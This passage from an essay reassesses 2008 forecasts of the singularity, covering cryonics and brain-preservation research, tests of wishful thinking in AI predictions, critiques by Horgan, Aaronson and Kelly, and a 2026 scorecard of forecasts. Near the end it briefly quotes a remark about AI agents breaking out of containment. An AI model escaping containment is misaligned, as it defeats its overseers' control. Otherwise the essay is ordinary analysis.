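k₁/k₂ = e^((Eₐ/R)(1/T₂ − 1/T₁))

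where Eₐ is the energy needed to start the reaction and R is the gas constant. Best used the value of Eₐ for an enzyme from rabbit muscle.

| Temperature | Slower than at 37 °C by a factor of | Time for six minutes' worth of decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 18 | 1.8 hours |
| −80 °C (dry ice) | 400,000 | 4.5 years |
| −120 °C | 3 billion | 34,000 years |
| −196 °C (liquid nitrogen) | 9 × 10²⁷ | 10²³ years |

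In *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever give the popular rule that every 10 degrees of cooling halves the rate of decay. The rule works only near body temperature. If it held all the way down to −196 °C, decay would slow by a factor of about ten million, and the decay that occurs in six minutes at body temperature would take little more than a century.

The harm comes from cooling and rewarming. Best explains that in slow freezing most of the ice forms outside cells, although many people imagine that it forms inside and bursts them. As pure ice grows between the cells, the remaining liquid becomes saltier and draws water out of them. The cells shrink, the salt reaches toxic levels, and the ice crushes the cells into the narrowing channels that are left. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, still disagree about whether the salt or the crushing does more damage.

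Vitrification avoids ice altogether. Some liquids, if they cool fast enough, thicken into a glass, which is a solid without crystals. Best compares this to lollipops, in which corn syrup stops the sugar from crystallising. Pure water turns to glass only if it cools by three million degrees a second, which is impossible for anything the size of an organ. Technicians therefore replace much of the water with cryoprotectants, chemicals related to car antifreeze that keep water molecules from lining up as ice. The mixture becomes a glass somewhere below −120 °C.

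Cryoprotectants are poisonous, and the damage grows with concentration, temperature and time. Faster cooling allows a weaker mixture, but large organs cool slowly because the time heat takes to travel from the middle to the surface grows with the square of the distance. Large vitrified organs also tend to crack between −130 °C and −196 °C as the outside shrinks before the inside. Best suggested that cracks would be easier to mend than ice damage because their edges are well defined. Storage at about −130 °C would avoid cracking, but by 2008 only a few patients were stored this way.

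### Kidneys that worked again

Best's strongest evidence for a whole organ was a single rabbit kidney. Researchers vitrified it, cooled it to −135 °C, rewarmed it and put it back into a rabbit, which lived with no other kidney. Best argued that a brain makes consciousness as a kidney makes urine, so restoring a brain's structure should restore its function in the same way. But a kidney only has to work, while a brain must also keep its particular connections. Without them, the revived person would not remember the patient's life, even if the brain worked perfectly.

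Researchers did not repeat the kidney result until 2023. Warming an organ is harder than cooling it, because ice can form during warming unless the temperature rises much faster than it fell. Han, Rao and colleagues (2023) solved this problem for rat kidneys in *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation*. They filled the kidneys' blood vessels with cryoprotectant and iron oxide particles, then stored the kidneys at −150 °C for up to 100 days. To warm each kidney, they put it in a rapidly alternating magnetic field, which heated the particles and so warmed the organ from within. The temperature rose by 72 °C a minute, above the roughly 50 °C a minute needed to avoid ice.

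Five rats received these kidneys after losing both their own, and all five survived the 30-day study. The kidneys worked badly at first, and a standard measure of kidney function took just over three weeks to return to normal. Rats with fresh transplants did better from the start.

A rat's kidney is tiny compared with a human brain. *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to vitrify volumes of up to 1.5 litres failed because of ice and cracking, and addresses volumes of that size using cryoprotectant solution. Whether living tissue of that size would survive the chemicals is a separate question, and *In vivo toxicity assessment of silica-coated iron oxide nanoparticles for nanowarming* (2026) lists several remaining obstacles to using the technique in patients.

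### Brain tissue that worked again

Best could point to slices of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories, that kept more than 90 per cent of their normal balance of potassium and sodium after vitrification at −130 °C. This was a sign that the cells' membranes and pumps were still working, but it did not show that the cells could signal to one another.

German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, showed that slices of adult mouse hippocampus can recover function after vitrification. They cut the slices about a third of a millimetre thick, soaked them in increasingly strong cryoprotectant, and cooled them to −196 °C at about 130 degrees a second. They stored the slices for between ten minutes and a week before rewarming them.

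The neurons fired again and passed signals across their synapses. German and colleagues then tested for long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. In one pathway the response rose to 138 per cent of its starting level in vitrified slices and 158 per cent in untreated ones, but with only seven slices in one group and eight in the other, the difference could be due to chance. In another pathway the vitrified slices strengthened more than the untreated ones. The vitrified slices used about a quarter less oxygen than normal. Slices that received the cryoprotectant without the deep cooling had nearly the same deficit, so the cryoprotectant caused it rather than the cold.

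Whole brains were much harder to preserve because water leaves through the blood-brain barrier faster than cryoprotectant enters. The first brains shrank to less than half their normal weight. By alternating cryoprotectant with a watery solution, German and colleagues kept the brains at about 70 per cent of normal weight, and they stored them inside the skull at −140 °C for up to eight days. Only one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and the researchers left the failures out of the analysis, so they say the results may show the best case. In the successful attempts, slices cut from the rewarmed brains again produced signals and long-term potentiation.

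No mouse woke up, and the recordings covered only the first hours after rewarming, because brain slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours anyway. A human brain would also be harder to rewarm. It weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse's and is about 14 times as wide, so heat takes about 200 times as long to pass through it. The mouse brains warmed by at least 4 degrees a second, but a human brain would warm by little more than one degree a minute by the same method, far too slowly for the solution used in the rat kidneys. German and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large organs or to people who have just died.

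A synapse that can still strengthen does not prove that old memories survived, either. The only direct test used roundworms. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that worms trained to respond to a smell still did so after vitrification. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) notes that nobody has replicated the result. Researchers could now attempt the equivalent in mice by training them and then, after rewarming, looking for a trace of the memory.

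### Fixing the brain first

A different method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, does not try to keep the cells alive. Technicians pump in a fixative related to formaldehyde, which binds proteins together and locks the tissue in place within minutes. They can then add cryoprotectant slowly, because its toxicity no longer matters, and cool the brain for storage. The brain is dead by every ordinary standard, but electron microscopes show its wiring in excellent detail.

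The American company Nectome offers a procedure of this kind. Its founder, Aurelia Song, says in *Less Dead* (2026) that it preserves every synapse in the body, and calls it "a non-Pascal's wager version of cryonics". Her team tested it on pigs. Future Timeline (2026) reports that, provided the procedure began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, the brains had intact membranes and clear synapses, and the team could trace nerve fibres through them.

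This finding is compatible with Best's argument that the brain survives for hours after the heart stops. He cited rats in which only 15 per cent of neurons in the affected part of the brain had died six hours after losing their blood supply. He also explained that after a few minutes without circulation the main trouble is in the blood vessels, which resist the flow when it returns. Neurons may well be alive hours later, but no preservative can reach them through blocked vessels.

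A 14-minute limit rules out most deaths, but it can be met when a patient dies at a planned time with the team in the room. McKenzie, a neuroscientist who studies brain preservation, agrees that a medically assisted death followed by fixation clearly gives the best preservation available, but he does not think worse preservation is worthless. If a fibre breaks off in today's images, future researchers might still work out where it went from molecules unique to each cell. Nobody has yet done this for a whole brain.

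Nectome's customers are also taking a commercial risk. Harms reports in *Nectome* that the company was selling places for $20,000, a theoretical discount of 92 per cent, which implies a full price of $250,000. Harms, who bought two places, thought the low price partly reflected severe doubts about whether the company would succeed.

### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Preserving the brain's structure is enough only if that structure holds memories. There is good evidence that memories do not depend on continuous electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and Best cites operations in which circulation stopped for more than an hour and patients had no gross neurological deficits afterward. It is less clear which structures hold memories.

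*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including 33 specialists in how brains store memories. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. Respondents gave a median probability of 41 per cent that an ideally fixed brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. For the harder task of creating an emulation that behaves as the original did, the median was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had recorded the brain's activity before death.

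Few of the neuroscientists gave an answer near the median. Their answers to the decoding question clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so they seem to form two camps. Replacing the 40 per cent in the first row of the probability table with 75 per cent raises the chance of success after a 30-year wait to about 16 per cent, while using 10 per cent lowers it to 2 per cent. The specialists were less optimistic than the other respondents, with a median of 30 per cent compared with 50 per cent, though that gap could be due to chance.

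The survey has weaknesses. Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others responded, and Kendziorra runs a cryonics company. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it should not have attracted cryonics enthusiasts in particular.

Doctors are more doubtful. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026), 334 American physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5 per cent for the chance that preservation would work under ideal conditions, and 47 per cent called revival implausible. Yet 71 per cent would support giving dying patients anti-clotting drugs to improve preservation. For patients who choose an assisted death, 44 per cent would support starting preservation before the heart stops, and 29 per cent would oppose it.

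### The cryobiologists' objection

Most scientists who freeze tissue have avoided any association with cryonics. One of them, Arthur Rowe, compared reviving a frozen person to turning hamburger back into a cow. The Society for Cryobiology officially holds that storing a body in the hope of revival is "speculation or hope, not science", because nobody knows how to revive a whole mammal from the temperatures used.

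Best replied that science often relies on indirect evidence. Nobody has seen the centre of the Earth, and engineers plan nuclear waste storage using models of the distant future. He argued that waiting to store people until a mammal has been revived would let many die who might have lived. But geologists can test their models of the Earth's core against every large earthquake, while cryonics has evidence only for separate steps, such as stopping decay and preventing ice from forming, and none for the whole procedure. Best's reply shows that offering an unproven procedure can be reasonable when the alternative is certain death, but not that the procedure is likely to work.

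Advocates such as McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, acknowledge that nobody can yet reversibly preserve a human being, and rest their case on saving the information in the brain for later. The hamburger comparison does not address this claim, because mincing destroys the arrangement of the tissue and vitrification is meant to keep it. The comparison is much more apt for patients who were badly frozen.

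Cryonics also faces practical doubts. A commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that a surgeon performs thousands of supervised operations before qualifying, while cryonics teams worldwide had treated about a hundred people in forty years. The paperwork after a death could take hours. Laboratory results with healthy animals are weak evidence of how well preservation would work for an old person who dies in the night after a long illness. Song and Dever, who work on preservation themselves, write that perfect preservation has proved much harder than the founders of cryonics expected.

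### Repair by molecular machines

According to a 2008 article in Alcor's own magazine, Cryonics, a science-fiction writer responded to this reliance on the future by comparing Alcor to a company that sells tickets to Mars without a spaceship, the money to build one, or even a plan.

In December 2008 Alcor's scientific board endorsed research on molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individually placed atoms. A 2008 issue of Cryonics magazine includes two articles by Merkle and Robert Freitas. One proposes building tiny factories out of diamond-like material, and the other describes how machines made in them might revive a patient. Enormous numbers of these machines would enter the body, map the damage, and put molecules back where they belonged.

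Richard Jones had argued against this kind of machine six months earlier in the IEEE report. He accepted that living cells prove molecular machines are possible, but said they are nothing like small versions of gears and bearings. At that scale, water behaves like a very thick liquid, surfaces stick together, and the constant jostling of molecules, known as Brownian motion, shakes everything. Proteins are soft and use this shaking to work, but it would interfere with a rigid machine. Jones thought engineers would do better to learn from biology, and he saw little prospect of diamond robots repairing people from inside.

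A frozen patient is neither warm nor wet, which weakens his objection for the first part of the work. If a spring of stiffness κ holds a part in place, heat makes the part wobble by a typical distance of

x = √(k_B T/κ)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Liquid nitrogen is about a quarter as hot as a living body by this measure, so the wobble halves. Stickiness remains, however, and sooner or later the patient must warm up, with the repairs either finished or continuing in exactly the conditions Jones described. His argument does not prove that repair is impossible. It removes the main reason for expecting diamond machines to do it, namely that ordinary engineering would carry on working at a smaller scale.

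### Revival as a copy

Emulation avoids the repair problem because it needs only a scan of the brain, and the tissue would never have to work again. A chemically fixed brain would do as well as a vitrified one, or better. But storage may not last long enough. The neuroscientists in the 2025 survey gave a median date of 2125 for the first human emulation. A patient who entered storage in 2008 would wait 117 years and, at a 1 per cent yearly risk of being lost, would have a 31 per cent chance of lasting that long. The neuroscientists answered in the autumn of 2024, before AI systems were doing much research, and may have been too pessimistic.

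Some people would not regard this as survival. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan told Hanson that he put his chance of physical revival below one in a billion and that a copy, however accurate, "just doesn't count". Hanson thought that people who refused to live as emulations might just have to die. Yudkowsky wrote that a patient need not accept copying, because a future technician could read the information from the brain and then put the same atoms back in their places. He added that atoms have no individual identity in physics anyway, and that successful revival would preserve whatever a night's sleep preserves.

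Later in the dispute, a commenter on Econlib's *I don’t want to achieve immortality through my work* (2009) thought that personal identity had little to do with cryonics. That is true of cryonics in general, but a person's view of identity affects which preservation method makes sense for them. Someone who doesn't believe a copy would be the same person depends on physical repair, and should avoid fixatives that the repair would have to undo. If they do believe it, their brain only has to be readable, and they can choose whichever method preserves the most detail.

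### Did the boom come?

Hanson reported in December 2008 that about a thousand people had signed up for cryonics in four decades and that about a hundred were in storage. Yudkowsky corrected the first figure to 1,400 worldwide.

At the end of 2021, Alcor alone had 189 patients and 1,397 members who had completed their legal and financial arrangements. Six months later, after it changed its membership types, Alcor listed 1,384 cryopreservation members and 193 patients. It has since passed 1,500 members, according to the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, and the study of its finances gives a later count of 252 patients. Europe has a newer provider, Tomorrow Biostasis of Berlin, which Kendziorra runs. Fortune (2024) reported that Tomorrow Biostasis had about 700 paying members and had preserved four people by the end of 2023.

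Together these two organisations have about 2,200 members, 57 per cent more than the world total in 2008, which is growth of less than 3 per cent a year over sixteen years. The current world total is higher because this figure excludes the Cryonics Institute, but even 4,400 members would mean growth of only about 7 per cent a year. The number of patients has more than doubled, mostly because people who signed up long ago have grown old.

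Miller's prediction depended on belief in a near singularity spreading, so slow growth does not refute it outright. The behaviour of people who already believed is better evidence. Yudkowsky knew more people who planned to sign up soon than people who had done it, and suspected that more had died while putting it off than had entered storage. Price was not the main obstacle. According to an essay in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the film director Stanley Kubrick told Playboy he would be interested in being frozen if adequate facilities existed. Such facilities existed when he died three decades later, and he could easily have afforded them, but he did not use them. Hanson blamed hostile relatives, and one of Yudkowsky's readers spoke of a tax on seeming insane.

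Miller's argument fits old people best, because they have much more to gain from a short period of storage. But when Yudkowsky suggested cryonics to them, they told him they were tired. The people who do sign up tend to be younger. The typical customer of Tomorrow Biostasis is a healthy technology worker between 30 and 40, and someone of that age who expects the singularity within 30 years will probably live to see it without cryonics.

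## Were the forecasts wishful thinking?

In 2008 Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day to stay alive until 2045, and people who had paid for cryonics hoped to be revived around then. All of them had strong reasons to want the forecasts to be right. Many critics thought this hope fully explained the belief in a singularity, and they wrote about the believers' psychology as much as about chips or neurons.

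### Religion and the fear of death

Zorpette began his introduction to the IEEE Spectrum report by observing that people in every culture and age have longed to escape death. He thought this was why wits called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks", after the belief that Christ will lift the faithful into heaven. He thought it also explained why conscious machines were forecast within 25 years, since one that arrived in 400 years would be no use to someone obsessed with dying.

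Horgan told the San Jose audience much the same. According to Wood, he accused advocates of using "rhetoric that is more appropriate to religion than science" and of endangering the reputation of science when it needed public support. In Scientific American he later called the movement a cult. He also rejected the New York Times's implication that the singularity deserved respect because so many successful people believed in it, saying he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists whose faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

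The comparison to religion fits Kurzweil well, since he hoped to live for hundreds of years and bring back his dead father. It fits Vinge and Hanson poorly, because Vinge thought the singularity might exterminate humanity and Hanson expected wages to fall to the cost of running a computer. Religions predict catastrophes too, but fear of death is a poor explanation for either forecast. Whether a machine can design a better machine also doesn't depend on whether the forecasts resemble religion.

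### The Maes–Garreau law

The suspicion about dates can at least be tested. Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed that some of her colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers shortly before they could expect to die. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she collected all the public predictions of this kind that she could find and compared their dates with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. By Brooks's account, they matched in every case, but Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, later stated the suspicion as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium.

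The journalist Joel Garreau saw the same hope in forecasts of other technologies, and Kelly named the Maes-Garreau Law after him and Pattie Maes. It holds that most of the favourable predictions people make about technology fall within their own lifetimes. The more damaging suspicion is that they fall just before the end of those lifetimes. Kelly's own chart of singularity forecasts gives little support to either idea. Only half the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. He also suggested an innocent explanation, since people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone.

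In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about artificial intelligence, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 of these. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17 per cent would have fallen within those five years.

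*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, used a later version of the collection and looked at age instead. If everyone expected to die at 80 and set their forecast for that year, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, giving a correlation of −1 between age and waiting time. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Neither test fully settles whether the forecasts were wishful thinking. Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, but uploading or a singularity might. AI Impacts therefore thinks the law could still hold for predictions about those, and Maes's lost data were about uploading.

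Kurzweil's dates are mixed evidence of wishful thinking. He would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, and if he had chosen it purely for comfort he would have picked an earlier year. In New York in 2008 he made a more convenient forecast, that after fifteen years, when he would be 75, life expectancy would rise faster than people aged. Life expectancy in the United States was about 78 in both 2008 and 2023.

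Armstrong and Sotala did find that many predictions put human-level AI about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The usual explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that he will have retired before the prediction can fail. But the non-experts, who were journalists and amateurs, had no research careers to protect, and they chose this range slightly more often. People may simply predict twenty years when they think something is possible but don't know how to do it.

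### What a motive can show

Suppose that a critic did prove that a forecaster was afraid of death. Bayes' rule gives the effect this should have on anyone who hears the forecast:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(forecast, if true) / P(forecast, if false)

If someone would predict a singularity whatever the evidence, both probabilities equal 1, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. His prediction is therefore not evidence for or against a singularity. Any argument he gives is as good or bad as it would be from somebody else, since a transistor count, for example, does not depend on the hopes of the person who publishes it.

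But much of a forecast consists of judgements that readers cannot easily check. Kurzweil chose which 49 machines to plot, how many calculations to credit to a synapse, and which fields to treat as information sciences. He badly wanted an early date, which is a good reason to examine those choices more closely. For predictions by non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala recommend hiding the author's name, or asking whether the prediction would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

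Sceptics have motives too. Hanson thought that hardly any good academics studied the singularity because most found it too silly. The fear of looking silly, like the fear of dying, has no bearing on whether the forecasts are true.

### Horgan's five flat fields

Horgan made a better argument at the Summit by naming areas of science and medicine where progress had been flat. Kurzweil replied that only information sciences grow exponentially, and that medicine was becoming an information science. Eighteen years later, the five fields have progressed at different rates.

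| Horgan's field | What has happened since 2008 | Still flat? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fusion | In 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of fuel that it had hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant sells electricity. | In the laboratory, no; as a source of power, yes |
| Ending infectious diseases | Yearly deaths from AIDS have fallen by more than half, but malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year and COVID-19 killed millions. Smallpox is still the only human disease that medicine has eradicated. | Partly |
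| Cancer | The American death rate, adjusted for age, fell by about a fifth between 2008 and 2022. | No, but the gains are slow |
| Gene therapy | Regulators in the United States and Europe had approved none by 2008. They have since approved treatments for inherited blindness, spinal muscular atrophy and sickle-cell disease, among others. | No |
| Mental illness | A schizophrenia drug that works in a new way reached American patients in 2024, the first in decades. The American suicide rate, a crude measure, rose from under 12 per 100,000 to about 14 in 2023. | Largely |

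Gene therapy best supports Kurzweil's argument. An inherited disease can be caused by an error in a DNA sequence, and the treatment is another sequence, so making DNA cheaper to read and write helps directly. Even so, some gene therapies cost over two million dollars per patient.

Cancer shows the weakness of his reply, because cures did not grow exponentially as genetic information did. The cost of reading a human genome fell more than 600-fold, from about $340,000 in late 2008 to about $500 in 2022, while the cancer death rate fell by a fifth. His claim is also hard to refute, because he could always say that a field that failed to speed up had not yet become an information science. To make it testable, he would have needed to say in advance which fields would become information sciences and when.

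Horgan returned to the subject in Scientific American in 2010, responding to Kurzweil's argument that the brain must be simpler than it looks because its design fits into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding deeper levels of complexity, and that ten years of work on the genome had produced little useful medicine. Kurzweil's figure limits the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but not the work of finding out what they do.

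### Aaronson's reasons

Scott Aaronson (2008) was more sympathetic than Horgan. In *The Singularity Is Far*, published that September, he agreed with Kurzweil that ending disease and death would be good, and accepted that nothing in physics rules out a singularity. But he gave five reasons for not spending his life on it.

The one he thought most important was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions, which they would have to settle first. Theoretical computer scientists are used to this. They can precisely state the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, and they know what would count as a proof, but they have no idea how to find one. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but for centuries even the best of them could not usefully estimate how far away a proof was.

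He also thought that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way why it was the wrong one. He could not say what might make uploading a brain look foolish, but almost every pre-1950 forecast of the twenty-first century he knew of seemed quaint. His next reason was comparative advantage, since other clever people were already thinking about the singularity and he was more useful elsewhere.

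Aaronson also considered the Doomsday Argument, which is based on when a person happens to be alive. If civilisations double in population every generation until they destroy themselves, about half of all the people who ever live belong to the last generation. Someone living in a crowded, fast-growing world should therefore not be surprised if the end is near. Aaronson took from this only "a certain check on futurian optimism". Michael Vassar, a commenter, countered that a person who expects doom should take technologies such as advanced nanotechnology more seriously, because they could kill everyone, whereas an ordinary disaster would leave survivors to rebuild.

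Aaronson's last reason was his own experience with AI. At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. Later he programmed football-playing robots at Cornell, which taught him much more about passing a ball than about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", barring surprises.

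Only the unanswered questions and this experience are relevant to when the singularity will happen. Comparative advantage gives Aaronson a reason to work on something else even if the singularity is ten years away. The Doomsday Argument is about whether people survive, not how fast they build machines.

He also objected to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Above a fairly low threshold, every general-purpose computer can simulate every other, although it may take much longer. If minds are like this, a person could in principle follow a superhuman mind's history by playing it "in extreme slow motion". This is a good answer to the idea that the future is unknowable in principle, but it is less comforting in practice, because a person who needs a thousand years to follow one day's reasoning will not be able to check it.

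### Is ignorance a reason to expect a long wait?

In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky agreed that Moore's Law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, but said that Aaronson was confusing not knowing how to build AI with knowing that it was far away. He argued that a problem feels hard to anyone who doesn't know the solution, whether the solution is five years away or five hundred. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were only five years away.

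Aaronson disputed the history because he thought physicists in the 1930s had understood quite quickly that a bomb was possible if a whole country turned itself into a uranium factory. Vassar replied that as late as 1939 most physicists thought a chain reaction impossible. But the main disagreement was about what sort of problem AI is. Yudkowsky had written of "AI's key", while Aaronson thought AI, like cancer, had a million little keys, each opening a door with more locked doors behind it.

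Yudkowsky's logical point does not depend on who was right about that. In a 2009 conversation with him, Aaronson described his uncertainty as being "in the exponent", meaning that he did not know even roughly how many zeros the number of years had. Suppose he had taken this literally and given an equal chance to 1–10 years, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000. The chance of success within t years would then be

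P(t) = log₁₀(t) / 4

which is 25 per cent after ten years and 31 per cent by 2026. Starting the range at ten years instead of one cuts the figure for 2026 to about 8 per cent, so the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. But nobody as uncertain as Aaronson said he was could treat the near future as safe.

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias, in *Aaronson on Singularity*. He conceded several points, including that programming an AI by hand looked very hard and that its arrival need not end poverty or despotism. His own concern was whole brain emulation, which he thought likely within half a century or so. Aaronson had thought it reasonable to spread the Enlightenment to the rest of the world before transcending the human condition. Hanson replied that people cannot choose the order of events and should try not to be taken by surprise. Study could reduce the ignorance that Aaronson treated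 as a reason to leave the subject alone.

A commenter, William Newman, may have made the most accurate forecast in the discussion. He guessed from the number of genes involved that designing something that learns like a baby's brain is no harder than designing a large operating system. In his experience, good designs usually arrived within about ten years of affordable hardware. He expected the hardware within a decade, which implied a design by about 2028.

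In *On being wrong about AI*, published in December 2023, Aaronson admitted that he had been wrong to place the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He wrote that ignorance is no excuse for assuming that everything will stay much the same. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had been wrong about the key to progress in AI. It improved mostly because engineers trained larger neural networks, which neither of them had foreseen. Kurzweil had come closer, but his dates seemed too precise for any sound method to have produced them. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, expressed the same discomfort in a comment on the post. He found Kurzweil's reasoning thin, but many of the predictions had proved accurate, "certainly better than my predictions".

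In 2008 Aaronson had also suggested that people might recognise superhuman intelligence by its ability to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a second or less. Newman objected that machines would transform the world long before they could do that. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes waking on 20 November to the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. At dinner the night before, someone had asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away.

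### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

At the end of September 2008, about three weeks after Aaronson's essay, Kelly published an objection about what would happen once a superhuman machine existed. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he allowed that one might well appear by 2045, and bet that it would emerge from Google, but predicted that "not much" would happen the morning after it arrived. He thought the Singularity Institute had confused intelligence with work when it described a machine that works out how proteins fold in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the parts for its first nanotechnology by courier.

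He called the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism". Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything that biologists have published, because the necessary measurements have not been made yet, and researchers can make them only as fast as cells age. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Computer simulations run faster than living cells, but researchers must still test them against real cells, which age no faster than before.

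*Think Twice*, a reply that a blog reposted in January 2013, disputes both parts of this argument. It argues that a better mind may need less data. About half the people in one experiment recognised Napoleon in a picture only six pixels by seven, and the ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon except the idea. It also argues that experiments can go faster. Between 1939 and 1945, governments paid for a burst of invention that included jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and electronic computers. A machine could copy itself thousands of times and run thousands of projects at once.

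Protein folding has since provided a test of the argument. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements that can take months. In that sense thinking did replace experiments. But the program had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over half a century, and no nanotechnology followed.

Kelly was right that experiments take a minimum amount of time, but COVID-19 vaccines showed that the minimum was much shorter than past practice suggested. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, so an infinitely intelligent designer would have saved only two days out of more than eleven months. Vaccines had usually taken about ten years, however. Companies shortened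 the COVID-19 trials by overlapping their stages, while governments paid for doses in advance.

Kelly's argument is therefore strong against the prediction that immortality would come soon after the first superhuman machine, which was the part of the forecast that mattered most to Kurzweil. It is much weaker in mathematics and software, where a computer can test ideas as well as propose them, and where AI has advanced fastest. Even there, thinking is only part of the work, because training a new model still takes months and a great many chips.

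Kelly (2017) extended the criticism to five assumptions, including that AI was already becoming more intelligent at an exponential rate and that intelligence could grow without limit. He found no evidence for any of them. There is now plenty of evidence that AI is improving rapidly, but still none that intelligence has no limit.

### The dates so far

| Forecaster | Forecast, made in or before 2008 | Position in December 2026 |
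|---|---|---|
| Good | Intelligence explosion more likely than not to begin before 2000 | Wrong |
| Goertzel | Singularity by about 2016, given enough effort | Missed, though he could blame the effort |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Models have passed short versions; his bet requires interviews of two hours each |
| Vinge | Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | Right that it would not come before 2005; four years left |
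| Brooks | Machines probably not as intelligent as people before 2030 | Already doubtful for much intellectual work |
| Kurzweil | Singularity in 2045 | Untested |
| Rattner, reporting what others thought | Gap between people and machines closes by 2050 | Untested as a whole |
| Hanson | Whole brain emulation within about fifty years | Untested |
| Aaronson | Human-level AI in many centuries or millennia | He has abandoned it |
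| Pinker | Never | No date can confirm it |

Pinker argued that being able to picture a future does not make it likely. He is right, and his domed cities and jet packs are fair examples, but he listed only predictions that failed. A list that also included pocket video telephones and machines that beat chess champions would have given his skepticism less support. He added that processing power does not solve problems by magic. This is true, but a great deal of it, combined with a good training method, solved many problems that he might have thought computers could not.

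Aaronson has reversed his position on the singularity. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptics of twenty years ago promised to worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved the most famous open problems in mathematics. He thinks they should now keep that promise. Tabarrok (2026), in a piece also titled *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes Aaronson as writing that the singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson's example of this unevenness is that he still unloads the dishwasher himself.

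Whether he is right depends on which singularity he means. Machines are speeding up research on better machines, as Good predicted. But the transformation of human life that Vinge and Kurzweil both described has not happened. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that, as most forecasters expected, AI has had no large effect on economic output or employment.

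Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored predictions from the previous eighteen months or so. Nearly everybody had been too cautious about the capabilities of AI. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting political events) did worst, and AI experts did better. Todd himself forecast in August 2025 that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a hard set of mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026.

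The leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly erred in the other direction, and they were just slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good estimate. They had the most to gain from exciting forecasts, yet they were closer to the truth than the superforecasters, who had no obvious stake. They also knew what their own laboratories were about to release.

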